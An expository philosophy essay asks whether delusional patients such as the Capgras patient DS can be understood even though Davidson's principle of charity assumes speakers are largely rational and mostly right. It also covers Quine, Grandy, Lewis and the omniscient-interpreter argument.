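# Understanding What a Delusional Person Means Without Treating Them as Rational

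## Delusion, rationality and three kinds of understanding

In psychiatry, a delusion is a fixed belief that persists despite contrary evidence. Delusions occur in schizophrenia, dementia, some cases of depression and after brain injury, and they range from an unfounded suspicion that a spouse is unfaithful to the conviction that one has died. They also interest philosophers because of an influential theory of interpretation, which holds that nobody can work out what a speaker means without assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right (the principle of charity). People with delusions seem to violate that assumption, yet they remain, in some sense, easy to follow.

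One good example is the Capgras delusion, the conviction that a lookalike has replaced someone close, often a husband or wife. Hirstein and Ramachandran (1997), in *Capgras syndrome*, described DS, a 30-year-old Brazilian man who had spent three weeks in a coma after a traffic accident. Over the next year he made remarkable progress in regaining his speech and intelligence, and a short test of his mental state showed no obvious deficit. But he regarded his father as an impostor. "He looks exactly like my father but he really isn't", he explained, adding that the man was a nice guy. When the experimenter asked why anyone would pretend to be his father, DS agreed that this was surprising and suggested that perhaps his father had hired the man to take care of DS and pay his bills.

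None of this is hard to follow. DS's father understood it well enough to attempt a cure. One day he walked into his son's room, said he had sent the impostor away to China, and introduced himself as the real father. In a later interview DS seemed to accept this, but a week after that he said the impostor had come back.

The puzzle is that DS also does badly on the tests people ordinarily use to decide what someone believes. He treated both parents as his parents on the telephone but took them for impostors face to face. His only evidence of a substitution was the appearance of the man in front of him, and he conceded that the man looked exactly like his father. If a listener may assign beliefs only to someone who is largely rational, then either the rest of DS's mind is rational enough for the listener to assign him this one belief, or the listener is relying on something other than his rationality,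 or "he means that this man is not his father" is a less secure report than it sounds. Choosing among these possibilities requires knowing what "understanding" and "rational" mean, and each word has several meanings.

### What psychiatrists count as a delusion

The usual definitions of delusion come from the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, whose fifth edition (DSM-5, 2013) contains two. Its chapter on psychosis, *Schizophrenia Spectrum and Other Psychotic Disorders*, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The glossary keeps an older, longer definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) reprints. Under that definition, a delusion is a false belief that rests on incorrect inference about external reality, that the person maintains despite obvious proof and what almost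 everyone else thinks, and that the person's own culture does not ordinarily accept.

The two wordings do not pick out the same beliefs, since the chapter's leaves out falsity, inference and culture. *Structure of the Psychotic Disorders Classification in DSM-5* lists the newer wording among the revisers' changes to the chapter's concepts. In *Delusional Belief*, Coltheart, Langdon and McKay give several reasons to doubt the older one. Often nobody can prove a delusion false. It is hard to say, for example, what would count against a patient's claim that an invisible agent controls her every move. Some delusions concern the patient's own mind, such as the belief that someone else has put thoughts into it, and so are hardly about external reality. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that critics of the culture clause see no theoretical reason to exempt a belief because many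 people share it, and that the exemption makes a delusion common to a whole group impossible by definition.

The chapter calls a delusion bizarre if it is "clearly implausible and not understandable to same-culture peers" and does not derive from ordinary life experiences. Its example is the belief that an outside force has replaced one's internal organs with someone else's without leaving a scar. An unfounded belief that the police have one under surveillance is not bizarre. The word "understandable" is puzzling here. A psychiatrist has to know what a patient is claiming before judging it implausible, and the chapter itself states the belief about the organs in one plain sentence. So the peers can hardly be failing to understand which claim the patient is making.

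Two more delusions will recur alongside Capgras. The Cotard delusion is the conviction that one is dead or does not exist. LU, a patient whose case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, insisted in tears that she had died about two weeks earlier, around the time she entered hospital, and was anxious to learn whether the hospital was heaven. She did not know how she had died, but she had come in with flu and suggested, "Maybe I died of the flu." The delusion took a different form in Jules Cotard's own patient, whom he presented in a lecture of 1880. She claimed to have no brain, nerves, stomach or soul. *Cotard's Syndrome in a Patient with Schizophrenia* recounts that she therefore believed she had no need to eat and would exist forever unless somebody burned her.

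A person with a delusion of reference believes that gestures, remarks or features of their surroundings carry a message for them. One woman believed that a man loved her and that enemies, including her family and classmates, were keeping them apart. She said she knew he loved her because he sent her messages through licence plates from a certain state and the colour purple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents her case as erotomania, the delusion that someone of higher status is in love with one. Her reading of the licence plates also fits the definition of a delusion of reference, and a patient can have both.

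Her beliefs also covered more topics than DS's did. Coltheart and colleagues call a delusion monothematic if the patient has a single delusional belief or a small set of them on one theme, and polythematic if the delusional beliefs range over unrelated topics. Capgras and Cotard delusions are usually monothematic, and delusions of persecution are typically polythematic. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. DS's delusion was mostly about his parents, but he occasionally spoke of "the other DS" and once claimed that there were two Panamas. Still, he differs greatly from a woman, also in the encyclopedia's entry, who described aliens taking over her body, then other people's bodies, as part of a conspiracy against the world. An interpreter can rely on nearly everything else DS says, but has much less to rely on with her.

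### Content, attitude and understanding

Every belief has a content, which is what it represents as being the case. The content of DS's belief is that the man in front of him is not his father. Content is distinct from truth, because a false belief has a content as definite as a true one. It is also distinct from attitude, the stance someone takes to a content. A person can believe, imagine, fear or hope that the man is an impostor, and the content is the same in each case.

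A listener can understand what a sentence says but be wrong about the speaker's attitude to it, such as whether she believes it or is imagining it. López-Silva, Núñez de Prado-Gordillo and Fernández-Castro point out in *What are delusions?* that the attitude is obvious in ordinary cases. For example, a woman who says she was thinking about what life would be like as a caveman was imagining something. When a patient says that she is dead, the attitude is no longer obvious. Philosophers dispute whether delusions are beliefs at all, though most of them agree on what the patient's sentence says.

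"Understanding" likewise has three senses. Grasping what someone says means knowing its content well enough to restate it, say how things would have to be for it to be true, and see what follows from it. For example, if DS is right, there are two men with the same face, and a blood test could tell them apart. Seeing someone's reasons means knowing what counts in favour of the claim from that person's point of view. Empathising, in the sense that matters here, means imagining what it is like to be in the person's state.

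A listener may manage one of these without the others. We can understand what the woman thought the licence plates meant without understanding why she took them as evidence of love. DS's reasons are partly understandable. Hirstein and Ramachandran suggest that his injury had cut the link between recognising a face and feeling the warmth that a parent's face usually brings, so he recognised his father's features but didn't feel that warmth. That would give DS something to explain. But they also ask why he did not simply conclude that he no longer felt warmth towards his father, and none of the reasons DS gave answers that. As for empathy, most people can probably imagine a familiar face no longer bringing any warmth. It is much less clear that anyone can imagine being LU, who believed she was dead and was talking to a doctor about it.

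A listener can fail to grasp what a patient is saying and still partly understand the patient in other ways. A visitor may be unable to follow a single sentence of severely disorganised speech, which the American Psychiatric Association calls "word salad", and still have no doubt that the patient is terrified. The association's diagnostic manual lists such speech and delusion as separate symptoms. Clinicians therefore already distinguish patients whose words they cannot follow from patients whose words they can follow but whose beliefs they cannot share. This is evidence only of how clinicians work, and a philosopher could reply that they overestimate how much they grasp of what the second group says. Karl Jaspers, the psychiatrist who did most to make empathy a clinical tool, thought that clinicians cannot empathise with some delusions. His term for these delusions, "un-understandable",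 refers to that failure of empathy rather than to a failure to grasp their content.

### Three standards of rationality

López-Silva and colleagues take a list of conditions for belief from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti. On the theory it describes, a state counts as a belief only if its content can be true or false and it is rational in three ways. For each of these ways, some delusions fail to be rational.

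One standard is consistency, which requires a belief to fit with the person's other beliefs (Bortolotti calls this procedural rationality). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the case of a woman who said in a single interview that her husband had died and been cremated four years earlier, and that he was a patient in the hospital where she was. These statements contradict each other only when combined with the belief that dead people are not hospital patients, which she presumably also held.

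Epistemic rationality, the standard of evidence, requires that a belief rest on sufficient evidence and change when good evidence against it comes in. The belief about the licence plates did not rest on sufficient evidence. DS kept his belief despite good evidence against it, having spent two years in the company of a man who looked exactly like his father and whom he accepted as his father over the telephone.

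Agential rationality is a matter of acting on a belief when the occasion arises and supporting it with reasons that other people can recognise as reasons. Many people with Capgras delusion make no attempt to find the missing spouse. Coltheart and colleagues add that patients who claim to be Jesus or Napoleon rarely try to contact their disciples or troops, but caution against making too much of this. Action needs motivation as well as belief, illness can reduce motivation, and a patient may realise that acting on the belief would lead to the hospital. Whether patients give reasons is harder to measure. In a series of 34 Capgras cases drawn from clinical records, *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* found no patient-reported justification in 21, though this may only mean that nobody asked. Where a justification was recorded, it was most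 often a physical difference that the patient saw in the impostor.

A patient can fail one standard and meet another. *Capgras syndrome in an elderly patient with severe organic comorbidities and aggression* (Zigic and Aljukic, 2025) describes an 84-year-old man who told his wife that she was not his wife, threatened her with the police, and broke down the bathroom door when she hid from him. He acted on what he said. He had also demanded to see her identity card, a sensible request to make of a suspected impostor. Superstition, prejudice and self-deception also violate the three standards, usually to a lesser degree, so these failures are not unique to patients.

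### False, irrational, insane

None of the three standards is a test of sanity. A thoroughly irrational gambler, for example, may be sane by every clinical and legal measure. Doctors decide whether someone is mentally ill by looking at symptoms, how long they have lasted and how the person functions. Under the American Psychiatric Association's criteria for delusional disorder, delusions must persist for at least a month, and the patient's functioning, apart from the effects of the delusion, must not be markedly impaired. Some of these patients can accurately report that other people find their beliefs irrational, but they disagree. Whether someone is legally responsible for an act, or able to consent to treatment, is a separate question, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is not obvious that the mere presence of a delusion settles it. A patient with a delusion may still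 be competent to sign a lease, for instance.

Whether a belief is true depends on the world, while whether it is rational depends on how the person formed it and what they do with it, so both true and false beliefs can be rational or irrational.

| | The belief is true | The belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The person reasons well** | DS, on the telephone, takes the voice for his father's, and it is. | A bank clerk checks a passport with care and accepts it. It is an expert forgery. |
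| **The person reasons badly** | A man concludes from his wife's untidy clothes that she has a lover. By coincidence, she has. | A woman concludes from licence plates that a man is sending her messages of love. |

The jealous husband is Jaspers's example, with some detail added. Coltheart and colleagues quote Jaspers's remark that a delusion of jealousy remains a delusion even if the spouse is in fact unfaithful, which sometimes happens only because of the delusion. On this view, a psychiatrist can recognise the delusion without finding out whether the spouse is unfaithful. The clerk is the opposite case. The clerk did everything right, and an observer who knew of the forgery could easily say what the clerk believed and why.

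Writers disagree about which cell a Capgras patient belongs in. The psychologist Brendan Maher argued that people with delusions reason normally from very abnormal experiences, which would put many of them in the same cell as the clerk. On his view, as another writer put it, delusions are "false but reasonable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two replies. One is that some people with the same kind of brain damage, and plausibly the same experience, never form the delusion. The other is that even if the impostor was a reasonable first guess, that does not make it reasonable to keep that guess despite all the evidence against it.

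## Why interpreters assume that speakers are rational

Anyone who heard DS say that the man was not his father could take for granted that "father" meant father, and ask how he had come to believe this. The argument for assuming that speakers are rational starts with an interpreter who can't take the meaning of any word for granted. She lives among people whose language is unrelated to any known language. She has no dictionary or bilingual guide, and she doesn't know what they believe. Philosophers call her task radical interpretation. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine introduced a version of it, in which a linguist has to translate an unknown language, and Donald Davidson, whom Quine influenced, built a theory of meaning and belief around it.

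Hardly anyone faces this task in real life. Philosophers study it, as Ludwig explains in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, because it removes the usual aids to interpretation, such as a shared language and culture. This leaves only what an interpreter must find in people's behaviour before she can treat it as speech.

### One utterance, two unknowns

The interpreter can hear what people say and see the circumstances in which they say it. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, assumes she can also tell when a speaker holds a sentence true. He argues that this does not presuppose what she is trying to find out, because she can know that a speaker accepts a sentence without knowing what it means or which belief leads him to accept it. His acceptance depends on both the meaning and the belief. Knowing that he accepts the sentence, she could infer either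 one from the other, but at the start she knows neither.

Davidson's example involves two friends who share a language. You see a ketch sail past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ in where the smaller one stands. Two explanations fit the remark:

- By "yawl" your friend means a yawl, and he falsely believes that this boat is one.
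- By "yawl" your friend means what you call a ketch, and he truly believes that this boat is one.

If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, Davidson thinks it more plausible that he uses the word differently from you. That judgement already assumes that someone who can see a mast clearly is probably right about where it is. You could question him further, but each answer would be another sentence he holds true, which you would again have to explain by both what he means and what he believes. More answers narrow the choice only if you assume that they fit together.

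Economists and philosophers face a similar problem when they try to work out what people want from what they choose. A woman who turns down a bet on a horse may doubt that the horse will win, or she may not care much about the prize. Davidson's solution is to find a legitimate way to hold one factor fixed while solving for the other, an approach that Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, traces to the philosopher Frank Ramsey's work on such choices. Davidson's interpreter holds belief fixed by assuming that speakers mostly believe what she does about the things around them, and then works out what their words mean.

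1. She notes which sentences a speaker accepts, and when. Some he accepts whatever is going on, as English speakers accept "2 + 2 = 4". Others he accepts only in certain surroundings, and she starts with these.
2. She finds that he accepts "Gavagai", a sentence Quine invented, when and only when she sees a rabbit pass in front of him.
3. She assumes that he also believes that a rabbit is passing. Without this assumption she has little reason to think that "Gavagai" concerns rabbits. For all she knows, he takes the animals for ghosts and is talking about those.
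4. She provisionally concludes that "Gavagai" is true in his language if and only if a rabbit is passing. She tries the sentence out on other occasions and watches for signs of approval.
5. She uses the sentences she has worked out to interpret others that are less closely tied to what anyone can see.
6. When her interpretation makes the speaker's behaviour look absurd, she goes back and either changes a translation or decides that he has made a mistake.

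An interpreter can drop the assumption of agreement in particular cases, but not in general. Davidson says that the purpose of assuming agreement is to make meaningful disagreement possible. You can disagree with your friend about a yawl only if you both agree about boats, masts and water. Davidson calls this assumption charity, and he writes that "Charity is forced on us" because an interpreter cannot identify a single mistake until she has assumed a good deal of agreement. He therefore doesn't think of charity as a kindness or as a bet that she might lose.

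Davidson later divided the principle of charity into two principles. The principle of coherence, as Ludwig describes it, requires the interpreter to find a speaker's beliefs, desires and actions largely rational in relation to one another. The principle of correspondence requires her to find the speaker's beliefs about his surroundings largely true, which is a stronger claim and has its own difficulties. Delusions pose a problem for both principles, but the charge of irrationality concerns coherence.

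### The people who seemed to accept contradictions

Quine's best-known argument for charity concerns logic. Early in the twentieth century, the French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl proposed that some peoples had a "prelogical" mentality and did not mind contradicting themselves. Quine replied that a report of people accepting contradictions is better evidence of a bad translation than of a prelogical mentality. The philosopher John Campbell, who applies the argument to delusion, retells it with an invented word, "alpha".

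A translator has decided that "alpha" means "and". On that translation, the speakers calmly assert "There is a largest number and there is no largest number". On dry days they reject "It is raining" but accept "It is raining and the ground is getting wet". They look thoroughly illogical. Then the translator pays attention to how they reason with the word, and finds that they follow two rules:

- From "A alpha B" together with A, they conclude B.
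- If supposing A allows them to derive B, they conclude "A alpha B", without committing themselves to A.

These are the rules that logicians give for "if … then", and they ensure that "alpha" has the same logical meaning. Suppose we start with "A alpha B" and assume A. The first rule yields B. Since assuming A has led to B, the second rule, applied to "if … then", yields "If A then B". The same steps with the two words swapped lead from "If A then B" back to "A alpha B". So anyone who follows the rules for both words can derive either sentence from the other.

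Once the translator replaces "and" with "if … then", the speakers no longer seem illogical. On dry days, they were saying that if it is raining, the ground is getting wet. Their remark about numbers becomes "If there is a largest number, then there is no largest number", which is a correct step in a familiar proof, since adding one to any supposed largest number gives a larger one. The translator could have spotted the error earlier, because nobody who means "and" accepts a whole sentence while rejecting half of it. Quine treated this pattern as a reason not to translate a construction as "and", in a passage that Jackman (2003) quotes in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*. More generally, Quine thought that "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation".

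The argument works well for words such as "and" and "if", because the way people reason with them is nearly all the evidence there is about what they mean. If a speaker broke every rule for "and", we would have no reason to think he meant "and". The argument does much less to rule out occasional mistakes. Ludwig describes an experiment in which psychologists show people four cards, marked E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to test the rule that a vowel always comes with an odd number, turning over as few cards as possible. The right answer is E and 4, since a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule, but many people turn over E and 5.

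It would be absurd to conclude that these people don't mean "if" by "if". Ludwig suggests that they may take the rule to hold in both directions, as listeners do when a card sharp says "If it has this mark on the back, it's an ace". That would explain why they choose the 5, and inattention might explain why they neglect the 4. He also points out that people understand the mistake when someone explains it, and that psychologists can count the answer as a mistake only because the subjects have otherwise understood the task. So the alpha argument rules out a people who have our logical words but never reason by them, but not someone who reasons by them most of the time and fails badly on one subject, as DS seems to.

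### How much charity, and by whose standards

The requirement that a speaker be mostly consistent and mostly right leaves open how much counts as "mostly". Philosophers answer this differently, and their answers affect what an interpreter may conclude about a delusional patient.

Jackman traces the principle of charity to N. L. Wilson, who proposed that a name refers to whichever individual makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. Wilson meant this as part of an account of what makes a name refer to someone, whereas Jackman reads Quine's remark about silliness as a rule of thumb for translators. The distinction matters because a rule of thumb can have exceptions, and DS might simply be one. But if charity is part of what gives words their meaning, a speaker who violates it but whose words still have meaning is a counterexample.

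The most demanding version requires the interpreter to maximise agreement. Davidson wrote in 1974 that we make the most sense of others when we interpret them "in a way that optimizes agreement", with allowance for errors we can explain. An interpreter who applied this to DS would look for a reading on which he was right. By "my father", he might mean "the man whose face gives me the feeling my father's used to". The man in the room does not give him that feeling, so DS would be speaking the truth when he says the man is not his father. The interpreter would have to give up this reading if it made too little sense of other things he said, such as that his father might have hired the man to look after him. On this version, an interpreter may ascribe a delusion only when every alternative would create more disagreement elsewhere. That seems too strict, because most of us would say that DS has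 a false belief without first checking whether some ingenious translation could make his words true.

In *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, Gibson (2010) finds both a maximising principle and a more permissive threshold principle in Davidson's early papers. Under the threshold principle, an interpreter needs only to find enough coherence in the speaker as a whole. She can then ascribe almost any single belief to DS, because he makes sense on nearly every other subject. The woman who spoke of aliens taking over one body after another is a harder case, and the principle doesn't help with her until someone specifies the threshold. The American philosopher David Lewis thought that ordinary psychology sets it. As Smithies, Lennon and Samuels explain in *Delusions and Madmen*, Lewis held that people must have "near-enough rationality", meaning that they are rational enough for others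 to predict and explain their behaviour by their beliefs and desires. Even with a clear threshold, two conflicting interpretations of a patient might both pass.

Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity in 1973 as a replacement for maximising agreement. Under this principle, the interpreter ascribes the beliefs she would have had in the speaker's place, including false ones. Grandy's example is a guest who has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The only man in view with a martini glass is drinking water and is not a philosopher. The only man who really has a martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden and the guest doesn't know he is there. Taking the remark to be about the man in the garden would make it true, but would plainly misinterpret the guest. The interpreter should instead ascribe the false belief about the man in view,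 because anyone in the guest's position would have made the same mistake.

This version is more natural for most errors, but it is harder to apply to delusions. If being in DS's place means having his experiences but keeping one's own healthy judgement, many interpreters would expect to conclude that something was wrong with them, so the principle would not support ascribing to DS the belief that the man is an impostor. If it means having his injured brain as well, the interpreter would presumably have the delusion too, but she could know this only by observing people like DS and working out what they believe, which is what she was trying to do. Grandy's principle therefore works best for the parts of a delusion that an interpreter can imagine arriving at herself.

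Lewis's own version, in his account of radical interpretation, starts with what the speaker ought to believe given his evidence and upbringing. It then allows for errors that the interpreter would understandably have made with the same history. In DS's case, that might excuse the first suspicion, when a familiar face failed to bring the usual warmth, but not holding on to it for two years. Lewis later went further, in a concession that Smithies and colleagues discuss. He accepted that someone might have a belief that the best interpretation of that person alone would not include, as long as they are in a state that plays the role of that belief in most members of their kind. This would allow even a very disordered patient to have beliefs, provided that most human beings are not like the patient. But it relies on facts about other people's brains, which an interpreter who has only behaviour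 to go on cannot use.

### Davidson on irrational people

Davidson accepted that people are sometimes irrational, but he thought that irrationality needed explaining and was hard to explain. If you find good reasons for what an irrational person did, you have portrayed the person as rational after all. But if you find none, it is unclear why the behaviour counts as something the person did for a reason, even a bad one.

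Davidson's "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982) discusses an example from Freud. A man walking in a park moves a branch off the path and into a hedge so that nobody will trip over it. On the way home, he thinks that the branch may stick out of the hedge and hurt someone, so he gets off the tram, goes back and returns it to the path. He has a reason for doing this, so its oddness alone does not make it irrational. Davidson supposes that the man also thought the trip was not worth the trouble, all things considered, and that he accepted the principle that one should do what one thinks best overall. His wish to move the branch led him to ignore that principle. The wish gave him a reason to move the branch but not to ignore the principle, so one mental state changed another without giving a reason for the change.

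There is nothing puzzling about one person's wish causing another person to act without being the second person's reason. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden, and you come in to look at it, my wish causes you to act but is not your reason. Davidson suggested that something similar can happen within a single person if the mind has parts. The beliefs and desires in each part make reasonable sense together, and a state in one part can affect another part without giving it a reason. Someone can then have two contradictory beliefs, as long as they are in separate parts. Davidson did not think that anyone could believe an obvious contradiction in a single thought.

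In "Incoherence and Irrationality" (1985), Davidson argued that a person is irrational when they depart from their own standards, which he thought they share with everyone else who thinks. Ludwig uses Davidson's phrase "perturbation of reason" to describe irrationality as a local departure from an otherwise rational pattern. That pattern also enables an interpreter to recognise the departure.

DS fits the picture of local failure well. He found the supposed imposture surprising and offered an explanation, so he evidently accepted that a strange claim needs one. But at least about his parents, he fell short of another standard that Davidson thought everyone shares, which is to believe what all the available evidence best supports. The idea of a partitioned mind fits him less well. DS thought that the man on the telephone was his father and that the man in the room was not. Those beliefs don't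 contradict each other, so a partition would have nothing to keep apart. Davidson's example also depends on a wish, and DS had no obvious wish to lose his father. The woman who said that her husband was both cremated and a patient in the hospital is a better candidate, since a partition would explain how she could hold both beliefs without comparing them.

Gibson objects to the idea that each part of a mind must itself be largely rational. His example is Freud's id, which he treats as a separate part of the mind that produces wish-fulfilling states and does not follow rational norms at all. The objection requires only that such a part be scientifically possible, not that Freud's theory be true. If it is possible, then dividing the mind into parts does not guarantee that every part with beliefs and desires will be rational. A defender of Davidson would have to deny that the id's states are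 really beliefs and desires.

### Does the method show what belief is?

If Davidson is right that nobody could interpret a stranger without charity, then any speaker whom an interpreter succeeds in understanding will turn out to be largely rational. This leaves open the possibility that someone who is not largely rational has beliefs that an interpreter cannot discover. To rule this out, Davidson needs a further claim about what beliefs are.

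Ellis searches Davidson's work for support for that claim. Some philosophers read Davidson as holding that to believe something is to be interpretable as believing it. If so, every belief can be discovered, and believers must be the way interpreters have to assume they are. But someone who thinks of beliefs as inner states, which behaviour reveals only imperfectly, has no reason to agree. Ellis finds little explicit argument for Davidson's starting point, and what he does find already appeals to interpretation. Davidson once wrote that understanding another person's speech always involves radical interpretation, which would at least have connected the thought experiment with ordinary life, but he later abandoned that idea. Ellis concludes only that Davidson's view of belief lacks support, and takes no position on whether it is true.

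Ludwig makes a related objection to the principle of correspondence by comparing it with induction. People who predict the future from the past have to assume that nature follows general laws, but as David Hume pointed out, their need for the assumption doesn't show that it is true. Similarly, an interpreter's need to assume that speakers are mostly right doesn't show that they are. Davidson answered that language is by its nature a means of communication, so the evidence for what people mean must be public. Ludwig thinks this answer is too weak. It may show that someone with similar beliefs and a similar language can understand a speaker, but Davidson needs it to show that any interpreter could understand any speaker in any circumstances. Real interpreters also have the advantage, which Davidson's interpreter lacks, of knowing that the speaker is a human being much like themselves.

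Defenders reply that there is no better place to look. William Child, quoted in O'Brien's *Gullible Yet Intelligible* (2006), argues that we have no idea of a rational agent prior to our practice of interpreting one another. Coherence also has support independent of radical interpretation. Ludwig asks us to imagine an agent becoming steadily more incoherent. Suppose that DS called the man an impostor but drew no conclusions from it, said the opposite a minute later, and applied "impostor" to chairs and the weather. At some point we would stop thinking that he had a strange belief about his father and begin to doubt that his words expressed any belief. This is good evidence that coherence affects whether we ascribe beliefs. It is less clear that it shows what beliefs are, since an opponent can say that we have only lost our evidence of his beliefs.

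Critics have therefore tried to describe people who have beliefs without the required coherence. O'Brien imagines a city called Gullible, whose moral code leads its inhabitants to believe whatever they are told. Mischievous tourists tell them falsehoods. The inhabitants have found out for themselves that the earth is round, but now also believe that it is flat. They say they expect no rain but take their raincoats. They argue fiercely that meat is murder but enjoy steak tartare with the tourists. Contradictory beliefs are everywhere in Gullible, yet O'Brien argues that we can understand the inhabitants because we know about the tourists and the moral code.

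The example counts against the view that an interpreter must find few contradictions, but it counts less against the requirement of coherence. A raincoat is evidence that someone expects rain only if that person wants to stay dry and acts accordingly, so O'Brien's own interpretation depends on the inhabitants acting sensibly on each belief. He also says that they are aware of at most one of two contradictory beliefs at any time, which is similar to Davidson's idea that a person can hold contradictory beliefs if they are kept apart.

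Smithies and colleagues go further and argue that there is no minimum of rationality that a believer must meet. They criticise Bortolotti for relying on real delusions, because real patients still reason to some extent. One man with Cotard delusion, who believed he was dead, inferred from the heat on a visit to South Africa that he must be in hell. He would meet a low enough minimum. They instead imagine a patient with "super-Capgras" delusion, who feels completely convinced that his relative is an impostor whenever he considers the matter. The feeling has no intelligible basis in evidence and plays no rational role in his reasoning, actions or speech. They think he still believes it, because being disposed to feel convinced of something is enough for believing it. They then extend the disorder to all of his beliefs, and finally to everyone in his community, so that Lewis cannot appeal to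 what is normal for the patient's kind.

A defender of charity can ask what makes this man's feeling a conviction that his relative is an impostor, rather than a conviction about something else. With DS, we would point to what he says, what he infers from it and how he treats his father, but the man in the example does none of these things. Smithies and colleagues answer that feeling convinced of one thing is a different experience from feeling convinced of another, and that the experience may help to fix its content, perhaps together with causal connections to the world. They defer the full theory, and without it the example will persuade mainly those who already think that a feeling can have a definite content whatever it causes. If they are right, the super-Capgras patient has a belief that no interpreter could identify from his behaviour, and Davidson's method would not have shown what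 belief is. An interpreter could still identify DS's belief, because he could say what he believed and answer questions about it.

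## How much error a mind can contain and still be about the world

Davidson's interpreter has to find a speaker mostly right about the world, as well as coherent. He thought that anyone could be wrong about any particular thing, but that nobody could be wrong about most things, even if their beliefs were perfectly consistent. Some delusional patients are wrong about a great deal, so it matters whether he was right and exactly what his arguments rule out.

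### Why a false belief needs true ones

In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson argued that someone must have a great many true beliefs about a thing to have any belief about it, even a false one. His example is the ancient people who supposedly believed that the earth was flat. If they did not believe that the earth is large, cool or solid, or that it circles a very hot star, Davidson asked, is it certain that they were thinking about the earth? Each true belief we take away weakens our grounds for saying that their false belief was about the earth.

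The example is not very convincing. People who ploughed the earth and walked long distances across it were surely thinking about it, whatever they believed about the sun. Davidson could reply that they had many other true beliefs about it, such as that it was under their feet and that crops grew in it. But that would mean they could think about the earth without getting the astronomy right, and it leaves open which true beliefs they needed.

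Ludwig gives a more modest list. Nobody can believe that there is a gun in the desk drawer without also believing that guns fire bullets and that drawers open and have space inside them. These general beliefs come with having the concepts of a gun and a drawer. Ludwig points out that, on the traditional view, Descartes's evil demon could deceive someone about every particular matter of fact, including whether there is a gun, a drawer or a desk, even if they had all the general beliefs that their concepts require.

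Holism about content is the view that what a belief is about depends on its links with many other beliefs. It gives us a reason to require that a believer know what guns are, but much less reason to require that the believer be right about where any guns are. This distinction is important for delusions. DS, for example, knew what fathers and impostors were but was wrong about which of them was in the room.

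Another of Davidson's arguments starts from the causes of beliefs. In a 1983 essay, reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson 2001), he argued that in the plainest cases an interpreter has to take a belief to be about whatever causes it. If rabbits regularly cause a speaker to accept "Gavagai", then the belief is about rabbits. We cannot first identify the belief and then discover that something else has been causing it. If this holds for a speaker's simplest beliefs in general, those beliefs will mostly be true, and Davidson concluded that "belief is in its nature veridical".

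DS's case shows why interpreters cannot apply this rule mechanically. His father's arrival regularly caused him to accept the sentence "That is the impostor". An interpreter looking only at this sentence and its cause would conclude that "the impostor" was DS's name for his father, and that DS was right every time. Davidson called the rule only roughly right and wrote that interpreters cannot deal with error one sentence at a time. They have to consider everything else the speaker says and does. DS's other remarks about his father make sense only if he was wrong about who was in the room.

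### The omniscient interpreter

An interpreter who follows Davidson's method will find that a speaker mostly agrees with her, but they might agree because they share the same mistakes. Davidson replied by imagining an interpreter who knows everything about the world, including what would cause the speaker to accept any given sentence. This interpreter uses the same method, so she too finds the speaker mostly right by her own standards. Since her standards are correct, the speaker really is mostly right.

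Pritchard (2013) sets out several objections in *Davidson and Radical Skepticism* and thinks the argument probably fails. Interpreters need charity because they don't know enough about the speaker, so it is unclear why someone who already knew the cause of every utterance would need it. Ludwig also constructed a parallel argument about an "omnignorant" interpreter, who is wrong about most things. If she too can understand the speaker only by finding massive agreement, then the speaker must be mostly wrong. We could reject this interpreter as impossible only if we already knew that nobody can be mostly wrong, and then we wouldn't need the omniscient interpreter.

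Michael Williams objects with the case of a brain in a vat, which a computer supplies with experiences exactly like ordinary ones. The omniscient interpreter would take the brain's remarks to be about the events in the computer that cause them, and would find them largely true. But the brain presumably thinks it is talking about trees and houses. If its beliefs are true only of events in the computer, it is still badly mistaken about its situation.

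Davidson came to regret the omniscient interpreter and said that if he could make his case with one, "it can be made without, and better". Pritchard thinks the better case rests on externalism about content, the view that what a belief is about depends partly on the thinker's causal and social surroundings. Davidson's version, which he called triangulation, involves two people who react to the same thing and to each other's reactions. When a rabbit runs past, the rabbit, the light reaching each person's eyes and the activity in those eyes all help cause that person's belief. The rabbit is the cause the two people share, and Davidson thought this is why their beliefs are about the rabbit and not about the light.

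McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objects that this refutes scepticism too easily. McGinn argues that if Davidson were right about charity, the traditional worries about whether there is an external world, or whether other people have minds, would not even arise. Since they do arise, McGinn concludes that Davidson must be wrong. A defender could reply that a worry can seem to make sense until someone examines it closely. Even so, a theory of what it takes to understand others should explain why most people can follow the story about the demon so easily.

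McGinn prefers a method in which the interpreter works out what the speaker perceives before assigning any beliefs or meanings. In DS's case, the interpreter would start from the fact that DS sees a man with his father's features, and then ask what DS believes about him. The method does not require those beliefs to be mostly true.

Even if Davidson's causal argument works against the sceptic, it sets no obvious limit on how wrong a patient can be today. Suppose that surgeons removed a woman's brain last night, put it in a vat and connected it to a computer that simulates her bedroom. This morning nearly everything she believes about her surroundings is false, because there is no bed or window. But she learned what beds and windows are from real ones, so her false beliefs are about those things and not about the computer. People with delusions are in a much milder version of her position.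 DS, for example, had known his father for years before his injury. The causal argument seems to require at most that people were largely right while they were learning to think and talk.

### What "most" could mean

Davidson conceded that "there is no useful way to count beliefs", and that it is therefore unclear what it means to say that most of a person's beliefs are true.

We cannot calculate what proportion of a delusional person's beliefs are false, because we could extend the lists of true and false beliefs indefinitely. A man who believes that an impostor has replaced his wife presumably also believes that the woman at breakfast was not his wife, that his wife was not in the kitchen at eight o'clock, and that she was not there at a minute past eight. He also believes, truly, that the woman is less than ten feet tall, less than eleven feet tall, and so on.

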